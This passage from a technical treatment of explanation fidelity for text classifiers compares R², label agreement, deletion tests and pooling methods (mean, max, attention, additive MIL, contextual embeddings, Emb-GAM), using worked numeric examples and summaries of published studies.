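Surrogate X gets every label right but predicts the scores slightly worse than a constant guess would. Surrogate Y follows the scores closely but mislabels the two borderline documents. Label agreement therefore ranks X higher, R² ranks Y higher, and exact equality doesn't distinguish them.

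R² also depends on how much the model's logits vary across documents. A surrogate that is off by 0.5 on every text has an R² of 0.75 if the logits are 1 and −1, but 0 if they are 0.5 and −0.5. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) instead uses label agreement for classifiers and relative error for models that predict a number. Applied to logits, its relative error would be 2% for predicting 5.1 instead of 5 and 50% for predicting 0.2 instead of 0.1, although both miss by 0.1.

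### R² in essay scoring

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, use R² as their main statistic and interpret an explanation only after checking its R². They trained six models based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to mark school essays. The essays came from three writing tasks with about 12,700 responses each, and each response had two marks, one for expression and one for conventions such as grammar. The researchers then tried four ways of reproducing the models' marks from 61 features of each response, including sentence length, vocabulary and the overlap between neighbouring sentences.

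| Surrogate | R² over the six models | Responses used to compute R² |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on six groups of features chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 | The same as for fitting |
| Regression on clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | The same as for fitting |
| Regression on statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | The same as for fitting |
| Random forest (100 decision trees) on all the features | 0.81–0.95 | A held-out 20% |

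Hemenway and Wolfe caution that these values are not strictly comparable. The three regressions were scored on the data used to fit them, while the random forest was scored on held-out responses. Models usually look better on the data used to fit them, so the comparison favoured the regressions, but the random forest still scored higher. The regressions' advantage was probably tiny, because each had only a handful of coefficients and was fitted to more than 12,000 responses. Scoring the random forest on its training data could have inflated its result much more, because it is flexible enough to memorise some of that data.

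In this study, unlike in SMER's case, fidelity was an empirical result. The six groups of features were easy to understand, but a researcher who checked only that would have been explaining a surrogate that missed at least 43% of the variation in the marks.

A high R² did not show whether DeBERTa was marking what it should. Hemenway and Wolfe computed SHAP values for the random forests, and stress that these values describe the forests, not DeBERTa itself. For the conventions mark, the leading features mostly measured how complete and connected an essay was. Features that a researcher had linked to the marking guide for conventions accounted for only 12–18% of the importance among the top 15. Hemenway and Wolfe could not tell whether DeBERTa rewarded long, connected essays when it should have been marking grammar, the 61 features measured grammar badly, or the researcher's links were incomplete.

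### Right labels from the wrong words

A surrogate can agree with a model on every document and still use different words. Suppose that "movie" has the same vector as "film", and so the same word score of 1. "Slow" scores −3, "but" 0 and "moving" 6, as before. The evaluation set has four texts:

| Text | Model's logit | Model's label | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving film | 3.5 | Favourable | film |
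| slow but moving film | 1 | Favourable | film |
| slow movie | −1 | Unfavourable | movie |
| but slow movie | −0.67 | Unfavourable | movie |

The rule "favourable if the text contains 'film', unfavourable if it contains 'movie'" matches every label, but it is entirely wrong as an explanation because the classifier treats the two words identically. The rule gives the wrong label for two new texts, "moving movie", which has a logit of 3.5, and "slow film", which has a logit of −1.

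Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this kind of error can occur even with perfect label agreement. Their proof uses two inputs that are always equal. The model uses only one and the explanation only the other, so their labels never disagree on real data. For a test with people, they built a bail classifier that used race and gender, which law students had said it should not use. An explanation that left out both and used previous jail terms and missed court dates instead agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of test cases. An explanation that included race and gender agreed on 98.9%, so fidelity barely distinguished the two.

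In the main experiment, each of 41 law students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations. Only 9.1% of those who saw the real rules would have trusted the classifier enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation. The gap is very large, though each group had only about ten people.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses separate terms for the two questions. External fidelity is agreement between predictions, and internal fidelity is agreement between rankings of the features' importance. The "film" rule has perfect external fidelity on the four texts but almost no internal fidelity. Testing internal fidelity requires a correct ranking of the model's features, which nobody has for most models.

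Comparing scores instead of labels makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose every document in an evaluation set contains "spike" as many times as "protein". If the classifier scores the words 5 and 1, an explanation that scores them 1 and 5 still gives exactly the right logit for every document. The swap can be detected only in a text that contains one word more often than the other.

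If an explanation gives each word one fixed number, predicts by plain averaging and is exact for every possible text, then its numbers must be SMER's word scores, because the average for a one-word text is that word's own score. This is a stronger argument for SMER than the 100% result, since only one list of numbers meets these conditions. However, it depends on testing texts that nobody would write and on leaving out any separate constant.

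### Agreement after the text changes

Testers can also alter a text and check whether the explanation predicts the model's new output. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does this by computing R² on artificial cases generated around the one being explained. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) delete up to ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) and measure the squared error of the predicted score. Many methods supply only a list of contributions, so Leemann and colleagues treat the list as a linear model in which deleting a token subtracts its contribution from the score.

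This kind of test can separate explanations with the same total. In "slow but moving film", the words' shares of the logit were −0.75, 0, 1.5 and 0.25. If each word instead gets the share of the word after it, and the last word gets the share of the first, the shares become 0, 1.5, 0.25 and −0.75. The total is still 1, so the fidelity formula still gives 100%, even though "but" is now the most favourable word in the review. The Shapley values from the earlier example, with their base value of −1, also add up to 1. The next table compares the three lists' predictions when one word is deleted.

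| Remaining text | Actual logit | Shares predict | Shuffled shares predict | Shapley values predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but moving film | 2.33 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.94 |
| slow moving film | 1.33 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.11 |
| slow but film | −0.67 | −0.50 | 0.75 | −2.56 |
| slow but moving | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.14 | 1.93 | 1.06 |

The shuffled list does worst, as it should. The correct shares do best but still get all four logits wrong, because deleting a word also raises the weight of the words that remain. Averaging the remaining words' scores, instead of subtracting the deleted word's share, gives all four logits exactly from the same word scores. The test therefore evaluates a list of numbers together with the rule used to turn them into predictions.

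The result also depends on how the tester alters the text. Replacing "moving" with a second "but", which has a word score of 0, gives "slow but but film" with a logit of −0.5, which matches the prediction from the shares. In general, a contribution measured from a baseline score r equals the drop in the logit when a word that scores r replaces the original word. Agreement under replacement can therefore be as automatic as SMER's 100%, so we learn little about this classifier from it either. Deletion does test the shares, because it changes the length of the text.

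Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, keep the ten words that an explanation ranks highest, mask the rest and check whether the model's label stays the same. On film reviews, the label stayed the same for 99.6% of texts with their own method, AIM, 79.0% with LIME and 56.8% with VIBI. This test shows whether the chosen words are enough to produce the label, but not whether their scores are right. In the four-word review, "moving" and "film" each keep the label favourable on their own, although their scores are 6 and 1.

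A method can also have an advantage in such tests if its training resembles the test. Vo and colleagues train AIM partly to pick words from which a network can recover the model's original label, which is close to what they measure. Leemann and colleagues fit one version of their method to the model's outputs on texts with random tokens removed. Its success would show that the method can learn to predict the effects of deletions, but not necessarily that it would do well in a different test.

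### Which property each version can test

The versions of fidelity bear as follows on the three properties that a reader might expect of a word's number.

| What the tester compares | Exact sum | Same number in every document | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Only the sign of the total | No | No |
| Scores | Yes | Only if one fixed list produces all the predictions | No |
| Scores after deletions | Yes, if the tests include the unaltered text | Only if one fixed list produces all the predictions | Yes |

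SMER's 100% fidelity result compares scores, and one fixed list of word scores produces all the predictions. The result therefore covers the first two columns, but only the shares have the property in the first column, while the word scores have the property in the second. The removal effect needs a separate test.

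## Maximum, attention and other nonlinear pooling

SMER's exact sum depends on both the average and the linear scorer. We can see what the average contributes by changing only the pooling and keeping the static vectors and the linear scorer. The examples reuse the review classifier, which has weights (2, −1), intercept −1 and the vectors (−1, 0) for "slow", (1, 1) for "but", (3, −1) for "moving" and (2, 2) for "film".

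### The largest value in each coordinate

Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate. In "moving film", the first coordinate comes from "moving" and the second from "film", so the pooled vector is (3, 2) and the logit is −1 + 6 − 2 = 3. The logit still splits exactly into 6 from "moving", −2 from "film" and −1 from the intercept. If two words tie for a maximum, the split needs a rule for dividing that coordinate's contribution between them.

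With max pooling, a word's contribution depends on its neighbours. In "slow film", both maxima come from "film", which contributes 4 − 2 = 2 in favour of the category. In "moving film", the same word counts against the category. With mean pooling and the intercept kept separate, "film" would contribute 1 to the score of every two-word text it appears in.

This change doesn't affect any word score, because the maximum over a single word is that word's own vector. It affects only how the words combine, so you can't detect it from the scores alone. As a result, SMER's Proposition 3 fails. For example, "Moving but" has a logit of 4, and replacing "but" (word score 0) with the higher-scoring "film" (word score 1) lowers the logit to 3.

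If a word supplies no maximum, its contribution and its removal effect are both zero. In "slow but moving film", deleting "slow" and "but" leaves the logit at 3. For other words, the contribution and the removal effect generally differ. "Film" contributes −2 to "moving film", but deleting it raises the logit by 3 because the −1 from "moving" becomes the maximum in the second coordinate.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, compared mean and maximum pooling on a range of tasks, and neither was better on all of them. Mean pooling correctly classified 73.1% of Yahoo questions by topic, and maximum pooling 72.7%. Maximum pooling was more accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another (83.8% against 82.3%), and mean pooling at classifying short questions (92.2% against 89.0%).

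Shen and colleagues consider maximum pooling more interpretable. When they trained word vectors for it from random starting values, most values ended up near zero, and the words with the highest values in a coordinate often shared a topic. One coordinate had "midfield" and "juventus" among its top five words. Chemistry terms had high values in another, although the dataset has no chemistry label.

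Rotating the vectors and weights together can change the logit under maximum pooling, but not under mean pooling, where the coordinates are therefore arbitrary. If we rotate the example by 90 degrees as before, "moving" becomes (1, 3), "film" becomes (−2, 2) and the weights become (1, 2). The maximum is then (1, 3) and the logit is 6 instead of 3. Even when a coordinate is readable, however, it describes the vocabulary rather than the decision on one document. Maximum pooling also doesn't guarantee that only a few words matter, because with 300 coordinates and about 100 words in a text, every word could supply the maximum in at least one coordinate.

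### Dividing by the vector's length

A developer may instead scale the averaged vector to length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The average for "moving film" is (2.5, 0.5), with length 2.55, so the logit is −1 + 4.5/2.55 = 0.76. "Moving" contributes 1.37 and "film" contributes 0.39. The intercept must be kept separate because the scaling doesn't affect it.

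In "slow moving", the same word "moving" contributes 3.13. The two vectors partly cancel, so their average has a length of 1.12, and dividing by this smaller length makes the contributions larger. All contributions in a text have the same divisor, so their order and proportions are the same as under mean pooling with the intercept kept separate.

A word's removal effect can have the opposite sign to its contribution. The logit is now 1.21 for "moving" alone and −3 for "slow" alone, but 1.24 for "slow moving". "Slow" contributes −0.89 to that text, yet deleting it lowers the logit from 1.24 to 1.21. None of this happens if the developer scales each word vector separately before averaging, because that only produces a different set of static vectors, and SMER's proof still applies to them.

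### A neural network after the average

In both cases so far, the logit could be split because the last step applied a linear scorer to a sum. A neural network applied to the average replaces that linear scorer. Suppose the network returns the absolute value of the average's first coordinate, which two simple units can compute. "Slow" and "but" each score 1 on their own, and "slow but" scores 0 because their first coordinates, −1 and 1, average to zero.

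An added rule can still produce contributions that sum to the score. If the empty text scores 0, the Shapley values of "slow" and "but" are both 0, which sum exactly to the score but don't show that either word alone scores 1. Piecewise linear networks, like this one, also allow a direct split. In "slow film" the average is 0.5, to which "slow" contributes −0.5 and "film" 1. In the one-word text "slow", the word contributes +1 because the network is on its other linear piece, where the weight has the opposite sign. A smooth network generally has no such pieces, so any exact split needs an added rule.

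The small network that Shen and colleagues normally put after the pooling step may add little accuracy. When they replaced it with a linear classifier on vectors that joined the mean and the maximum, accuracy fell from 73.53% to 73.18% on the Yahoo questions and from 93.76% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews. Both datasets have fairly long texts, so the loss could be larger on short ones.

### Attention as a value and an importance

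Attention pooling is a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the text. The usual recipe gives each word a number and applies softmax, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. If a linear scorer follows, the logit is

λ(A) = Σ αⱼ λ(wⱼ),

where αⱼ is the weight of the j-th word. The terms always add up exactly, and the intercept can stay inside the word scores.

Leemann and colleagues build their explanation method, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), on this formula. It describes each word by two numbers, a value v and an importance s, and predicts the logit as

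F = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

A word's value is the logit of that word alone, which is SMER's word score. Its importance determines how much weight it gets relative to the other words. If all importances are equal, every αᵢ is 1/N and F is the average of the values, which is SMER's Proposition 1. If they differ, exp(s) weights each word, like the fixed weights a developer might assign by rarity.

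In the example, let exp(s) be 3 for "moving" and "slow", 1 for "film" and 0.2 for "but". "Moving film" then has a logit of (3 × 6 + 1 × 1)/4 = 4.75, and "moving" contributes 4.5 of it. In "slow moving", the weights are equal, the logit is 1.5 and "moving" contributes 3. Under mean pooling, "moving" would contribute 3 in both texts. Proposition 3 fails here too. Replacing "but" with "film" in "moving but" lowers the logit from 5.63 to 4.75, even though "film" has a higher value, because "film" takes more weight away from "moving".

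Scoring one-word texts gives the values, and then scoring two-word texts gives the importances. "Moving" alone scores 6, "film" alone scores 1 and together they score 4.75, so "moving" has a weight of (4.75 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.75, three times that of "film". Adding the same constant to every importance doesn't change the weights, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances. They found this minimal method numerically unstable on real models, and by default they fit SLALOM to 5,000 random two-token texts made from the document's own tokens.

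The pooling methods compare as follows, with static vectors throughout.

| Pooling | Exact sum for one document | Same number in every document | Contribution equals removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | The word score, but not its share | No |
| Maximum | Yes, with a rule for ties | No | For words that supply no maximum |
| Attention | Yes | Value and importance, if the model keeps both fixed | No |
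| Mean divided by its length | Yes, with the intercept apart | Only before the division | No |
| Network after the mean | Only with an added rule or within one straight piece | No | No |

"No" in the last column means that the two are not equal in general. They can coincide in a particular text.

### What repeating a word proves

Leemann and colleagues also prove a negative result about transformers, the networks behind BERT and GPT, which stack layers of attention. An additive model, in their sense, gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up:

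F = b + Σ w(tᵢ).

They prove that a transformer without position information can't represent such a model, apart from trivial cases.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word. In an additive model, each repetition of a word with weight 1.5 raises the logit by 1.5. In a transformer, all the copies enter with the same vector, so softmax gives each of k copies a weight of 1/k, and averaging k identical vectors gives that vector back. Each copy therefore leaves the layer with the same vector however many copies there are. This holds for any number of layers, so the output is the same for one copy or a hundred. The argument also applies to networks with several sets of attention weights and to networks in which each word can attend only to earlier ones. It also rules out additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position.

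Mean pooling has the same limitation. "Moving moving" averages to (3, −1) and scores 6, just like "moving", so SMER's classifier can't represent a sum of fixed weights. The proof rules out a single list of numbers that adds up to the logit for texts of every length. An exact sum for each document is still possible, and mean pooling and attention with a linear scorer both provide one. SHAP's additive property also still holds, because SHAP computes a new list for each document. Problems arise when someone uses such a list to predict the logit of a different text.

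Real transformers receive position information, usually as a position vector added to each word's vector, so two copies of "moving" have different vectors and the proof no longer applies. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, far beyond what a realistic network can store.

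That reply is weaker than the proof, because a network doesn't need to store each sequence separately. Equal attention gives the average word weight, and the text's length can be worked out from the average position vector. Multiplying the two gives the sum of the word weights. BERT also puts a special marker in front of every text, which the theory treats as an ordinary token. Suppose the marker has value 0 and the same importance as "moving". One, two and three copies of "moving" then give logits of 3, 4 and 4.5, so repetition does change the output, though not in equal steps. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained transformers behave additively.

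### A ten-word vocabulary

Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which the additive rule is true by design. Its vocabulary has ten words with fixed weights, including 1.5 for "perfect", 0.6 for "good", 0 for "movie" and −1.5 for "worst". They generated texts of about 15 random words, added the weights in each text to get its logit, and sampled its label with the corresponding probability. Then they trained BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with their usual position information, and tested them on texts that repeat "perfect".

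A simple network with two fully connected layers roughly learned the straight line. The transformers gave nearly constant outputs, regardless of how many layers they had. A four-layer BERT gave about 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", where the rule gives 1.5 and 3. SHAP values were too high for short texts and too low for long ones, because SHAP divides a nearly constant output among more copies of the word as the text gets longer. The same BERT gave −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect", which is close to the average of its outputs for the two words separately.

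A text of one repeated word is unlike anything in the training data, so this test mainly shows how the models extrapolate. A second test measured how well different surrogates matched the trained models on 10,000 new, ordinary texts. For a two-layer BERT, the mean squared error was 0.28 with a linear surrogate and 0.10 with SLALOM. For a two-layer GPT-2, the errors were 0.25 and 0.22, a much smaller advantage. A surrogate with a separate weight for each word in each position did worse than the linear one. Since the linear model is a special case of this surrogate, its larger error must come from the way it was fitted.

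The linear surrogate's error is also modest in absolute terms. The true logits have a variance of about 5.6, calculated from the published weights and frequencies. If BERT's outputs vary about as much, an error of 0.28 is 5% of the variation. Most texts had between 10 and 20 words, and among texts of equal length an average is a rescaled sum. A transformer can therefore fail badly on repeated words and still appear nearly additive on typical texts.

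Leemann and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with data generated by SLALOM's own formula. Transformers learned this data well, and SLALOM models fitted to the transformers recovered the true logits with mean squared errors below 0.0002.

### Predicting deletions and ranking words

In the test with up to ten random deletions, SLALOM's squared error on real reviews was up to 70% lower than that of the closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the words. This version of SLALOM was fitted to texts with up to five tokens removed, so some of its advantage may come from the choice of those texts and some from having two numbers per word.

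Many tests of explanations need a single ranking of words, so Leemann and colleagues reduce the two numbers to one "linearised" score. They imagine fading a word out gradually and differentiate F with respect to its presence. Direct differentiation gives

αᵢ(vᵢ − F).

F belongs in the expression because gradually removing a word from an average changes the result only if the word's value differs from the average. The paper's appendix derives this expression, but the next line replaces it with vᵢ exp(sᵢ) and calls the two proportional, which is true only if F is zero.

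The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a text consists of "good", with value 4 and exp(s) = 3, and "superb", with value 6 and exp(s) = 1. The logit is 4.5. The simplified score is 12 for "good" and 6 for "superb", so "good" ranks first. The derivative is −0.375 for "good" and +0.375 for "superb". Deleting each word separately confirms the sign of its derivative. Without "good" the logit rises to 6, and without "superb" it falls to 4.

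The simplified score still ranks the words within a text by αᵢvᵢ, their terms in the exact sum, because exp(sᵢ) is αᵢ times a factor common to all of them. It shows how much of the logit each word makes up, while the derivative approximates the effect of deleting the word. No list can do both unless F is zero, because the terms add up to F and the derivatives always add up to zero.

Leemann and colleagues used the simplified score in a deletion test. They removed the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how far the model's score fell, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with a larger fall being better.

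| Method | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM, fitted to deletions | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM, fitted to two-token texts | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |

On IMDB, SHAP and the deletion-fitted SLALOM are effectively tied, since the standard errors are about 0.01. On Yelp, SHAP is clearly ahead of both SLALOM versions. With 5,000 samples, SHAP took 11.6 seconds per explanation and the two-token SLALOM took 2.0. The deletion-fitted version, which was designed to predict small deletions, ranked words poorly on Yelp, perhaps because the ranking test eventually removes far more than five tokens. Keeping F in the score might also have improved SLALOM's rankings.

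### Do attention weights explain a decision?

People often present attention weights as the explanation. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) argued for this in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, for settings where one label covers a collection of parts, such as a tissue slide cut into small patches. A slide counts as cancerous if at least one patch is, and the patches responsible should receive high weights. Ilse et al. add that the weights are only a proxy for individual patch scores. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) offers some theoretical support for text. It analyses a one-layer attention classifier with a linear scorer and shows that training makes its attention select the words that correlate most with the labels.

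In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) raise four objections to using attention weights as explanations. A weight doesn't show whether a patch counted for or against a class. With several classes, it doesn't show which one the patch affected. If a neural network follows the pooling, a patch's effect isn't proportional to its weight, and patches can interact inside that network. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) likewise notes that patches with low attention can contribute substantially to the prediction.

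With a linear scorer, the last two objections disappear but the others remain. In "slow moving", both words have an attention weight of 0.5, but they contribute −1.5 and 3. Multiplying each weight by the word's value gives the correct contributions. Many networks compute several sets of attention weights, called heads, and each word then needs a value for each head. The classifier in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), for example, averages the outputs of its heads, so a word's contribution is its weight times its value, averaged over the heads. The attention weights therefore contain information about the decision, but an exact explanation also needs the values.

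### Scoring each part before pooling

Javed and colleagues propose a change to the model. An ordinary attention classifier for tissue slides multiplies each patch's vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a neural network. Their additive version passes each weighted vector through the network separately and then adds up the outputs:

network(Σ αᵢhᵢ) becomes Σ network(αᵢhᵢ),

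where hᵢ is the vector of patch i. Each output is a contribution, positive or negative, to each class, and the contributions add up exactly to the class logits.

The two formulas define different models. In the absolute-value example, "slow but" scores 0 when the network is applied after averaging, but 1 when the network scores each word first and the classifier then averages the scores. The additive version can't represent the cancellation between the two words. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that it is less expressive, though they found no loss in practice.

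| Accuracy | Breast cancer spread | Lung cancer type | Kidney cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.751 | 0.830 | 0.918 |
| Mean pooling, additive | 0.734 | 0.866 | 0.902 |
| Attention | 0.773 | 0.883 | 0.878 |
| Attention, additive | 0.830 | 0.886 | 0.915 |

Some scores rise with the additive constraint and others fall, and the study gives no error bars. The breast cancer test set has only 129 slides, so even the rise from 0.773 to 0.830 comes from about seven slides. The results suggest that the constraint does little harm to performance on these tasks, but not that it improves it.

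Javed and colleagues also drew two heatmaps from the same additive model, one of contributions and one of attention weights, and compared them with a pathologist's outlines of the cancer. The contributions matched better, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.42 against 0.36.

They also state that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values. This holds if removing one patch leaves the other terms unchanged, but softmax redistributes the weights when a patch is removed. The same happens with words. In "moving film" with the attention weights above, the contributions are 4.5 and 0.25. If we recompute the weights after each removal and score an empty text as 0, the Shapley values are 4.875 and −0.125, so the contribution of "film" changes sign.

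Without attention, the additive design keeps all of SMER's guarantees. A developer can use any network to turn each static word vector into a word score, and then average the scores. SMER, whose scorer is linear, can explain even a classifier that was not designed to be additive.

### Pooling scores by their size

Recent designs score the parts first and then give the highest scores the most weight. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) classifies very long texts this way. It cuts a text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, then encodes each excerpt separately and scores it for each class. In the basic version, the logit for a class is the highest score any excerpt receives for it. The explanation is one passage per class, and Cadigan and colleagues describe these passages as guaranteed to have the most impact on the decision.

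The guarantee covers the exact sum, which has only one term, but not the effect of removing an excerpt. If the top two excerpts score 4.0 and 3.9, deleting the top one lowers the logit by only 0.1. Such close scores are likely because a new excerpt starts every 64 tokens and neighbouring excerpts share three quarters of their text.

A high score for an excerpt can also be wrong about that excerpt, because training uses only the label of the whole text. Cadigan and colleagues trained one model to predict the political bias of news outlets, using the average of the top three excerpts. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for outlets but only 0.39 for individual articles.

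Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Their classifier is meant to locate the first mistake in a language model's step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem, but it is trained only on whether the final answer was correct. It gives each step an error probability based on all the text up to that point. With maximum pooling, it soon produced meaningful outputs only for the last step, where the whole solution was available, and a trivial value for all the others. The pooled score could still be attributed exactly to one step, but that attribution was useless for locating the mistake.

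They replaced the maximum with a softmax-weighted average in which a step with error probability p has weight proportional to exp(p/α). Here α is a temperature, not an attention weight. The average approaches the maximum as α approaches zero and the mean as α grows. For two steps with error probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5, the maximum is 0.9, and a temperature of 0.2 gives 0.886. In SLALOM's terms, each step's value also determines its importance.

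Jia and colleagues prove that, with a low enough temperature and a mild assumption about the data, a model reaches the lowest possible training loss only if it labels every step correctly. In a comparison of pooling methods, a temperature of 0.2 worked best and came close to a model trained on labels for each step. In their main experiments, they chose 1.0 after trying 20 settings and averaged an F1 of 40.2 on a test of finding the first error, against 38.1 for the best competing method. The proof requires a low temperature, but in practice a very low one gives nearly all the training signal to one step.

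This pooling can also break the monotonicity that SMER's Proposition 3 guarantees for averages. At a temperature of 0.2, raising the second step's error probability from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the pooled probability from 0.886 to 0.872, because the second step takes weight from the first, which has a higher error probability.

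## Contextual embeddings from language models

A developer can keep mean pooling and the linear scorer but take the vectors from a language model. The model processes the whole text and produces one vector for each position (a word or piece of a word). The vector for "good" then depends on the words around it.

### Exact over positions

If hⱼ(A) is the vector at position j of document A, the first steps of SMER's proof still work:

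λ(A) = b + β·((1/N) Σ hⱼ(A)) = (1/N) Σ (b + β·hⱼ(A)).

Each term in the last sum is a position score, and the average of these scores is exactly the document's logit. The proof fails only at its last line, because b + β·hⱼ(A) is no longer the score of a one-word document.

Suppose a film review classifier is built on a model that reads from left to right, such as GPT or Llama, so each vector depends only on its own word and the words before it. The intercept is zero, and the one-word texts "not", "very" and "good" have logits of −3, 1 and 4. In "not good", the position scores are −3 and −2, which average to a logit of −2.5. In "very good", they are 1 and 5, and the logit is 3.

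Deleting "good" lowers the logit from −2.5 to −3, so the word helps the review slightly, even though the score at its position is −2. That score reflects "not" and "good" together, and it appears at the second position only because the model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "not" can't depend on what follows. BERT uses context from both directions and could spread the same effect over both positions. Two classifiers could therefore give every text the same logit but different position scores, with each set exact for its own classifier.

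A position's score also changes from one document to the next, and it doesn't predict the effect of removing the word there, since deleting a word can change the vectors at the other positions. Of the three properties a reader might expect of a word's score, only the exact sum remains, and it applies to position scores.

### SMER's two proposals

Dvořáčková and colleagues expected that contextual embeddings might predict citations better, but chose static ones because they allow simple explanations. They outlined two ways to adapt SMER to contextual embeddings but did not test either. One is to average a word's contextual vectors over all its occurrences in the training texts and use the result as a static embedding. The other is to train the classifier on averages of the contextual vectors, then score each word by running it through the language model as a one-word text.

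Suppose the whole training corpus is "not good" and "very good". "Good" has a position score of −2 in the first phrase and 5 in the second, so its averaged vector scores 1.5. The next table shows the logits each list of word scores implies.

| Text | Logit of the contextual classifier | Averaged occurrences imply | One-word texts imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −2.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| very good | 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

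Neither list reproduces the contextual classifier's logits. The first proposal avoids this mismatch by building the documents from the averaged vectors too, which changes the classifier. With the same weights, −0.75 and 1.25 would then be the classifier's real outputs, and all of SMER's propositions would hold. However, the vectors would no longer reflect the context of each occurrence, so "good" would have the same vector after "not" as after "very". A word that never occurs in the corpus would have no vector.

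Someone might use the list of averaged scores to explain the original contextual classifier instead. The list would be 1.75 too high for "not good" and 1.75 too low for "very good", so its errors would cancel over the corpus even though it could be wrong about every document. The errors cancel in any training corpus if we weight documents by length, because averaging only regroups the position scores by word.

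The second proposal keeps the contextual classifier and gives up the exact sum. Dvořáčková and colleagues warn that nobody has established their three propositions for this case. The example contradicts Proposition 1, because the word scores for "not good" average to 0.5 while the phrase has a logit of −2.5. Proposition 3 also fails. If "bad" scores −4 alone and "not bad" has a logit of 1, replacing "bad" with the higher-scoring "good" lowers the logit from 1 to −2.5. Only Proposition 2 still holds. The one-word scores are real outputs of the classifier, but single words look nothing like the abstracts it was trained on.

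### Embedding phrases one at a time

Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, restore an exact sum by limiting how much context each vector can contain. Their method splits a text into words and short phrases, such as pairs or triples of neighbouring words. It runs each one through BERT on its own, adds up the resulting vectors and fits a linear model to the total:

logit = b + β·Σ φ(xᵢ),

where φ(xᵢ) is the vector of the i-th word or phrase. Each phrase then has a fixed coefficient, β·φ(x), which a developer can store in a dictionary. Making a prediction requires only looking up the coefficients and adding them, without running BERT.

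Because the model adds vectors instead of averaging them, a phrase's coefficient has all three properties, like a word's weight in a bag-of-words model. Single words are less simple because deleting one also removes the phrases that contain it. Suppose the coefficients are −1 for "not", 2 for "good" and −4 for "not good", with an intercept of zero. The logit for "not good" is −3, and deleting "not" removes the −1 and the −4, which raises the logit to 2. Deleting a word from the middle of a longer text also creates a new pair from its neighbours. Assigning one number to each word requires a rule for dividing the −4. Shapley values split it equally, which gives "not" −3 and "good" 0.

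Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, present the same method under the name Aug-Linear, as one of a family called Aug-imodels. In their model of film reviews, "not" and "bad" both have negative coefficients, while "not bad" has a positive one. The two papers give these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotion in tweets |
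|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words and phrases | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| GloVe (static embeddings) | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 73.1 |
| Emb-GAM, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Emb-GAM with phrases | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

With single words only, Emb-GAM is about as accurate as the bag of words and phrases, so nearly all its advantage comes from the phrases. A bag-of-phrases model has trouble learning weights for phrases because most are rare. In the financial news data, 91% of three-word phrases occur only once. Emb-GAM avoids this problem by learning only one weight per embedding coordinate, which is also how SMER's classifier handles rare words.

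The gains also depend on fine-tuning. For the figures above, Singh and Gao first fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, meaning they continued its training on the task itself. With the original BERT, Emb-GAM's accuracy was 84.1%, 78.1%, 82.8% and 67.1%, which beats the bag of words and phrases only on Rotten Tomatoes. Singh and Gao conclude that fine-tuning helps considerably, but their figures for DistilBERT show the opposite on three of the four datasets, so it is hard to know how large the effect is.

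Fine-tuned BERT is still four to six percentage points more accurate than Emb-GAM. Some of that gap is probably due to Emb-GAM discarding wider context. A model limited to three-word phrases can't connect "not" with "good" in "not, in the end, very good". Singh and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses the additive model for texts where its confidence is high and fine-tuned BERT for the rest. When the additive model handled half the texts, average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. The decisions on that half have exact explanations, though those texts are the easier ones to classify.

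### Linear probes on a language model's vectors

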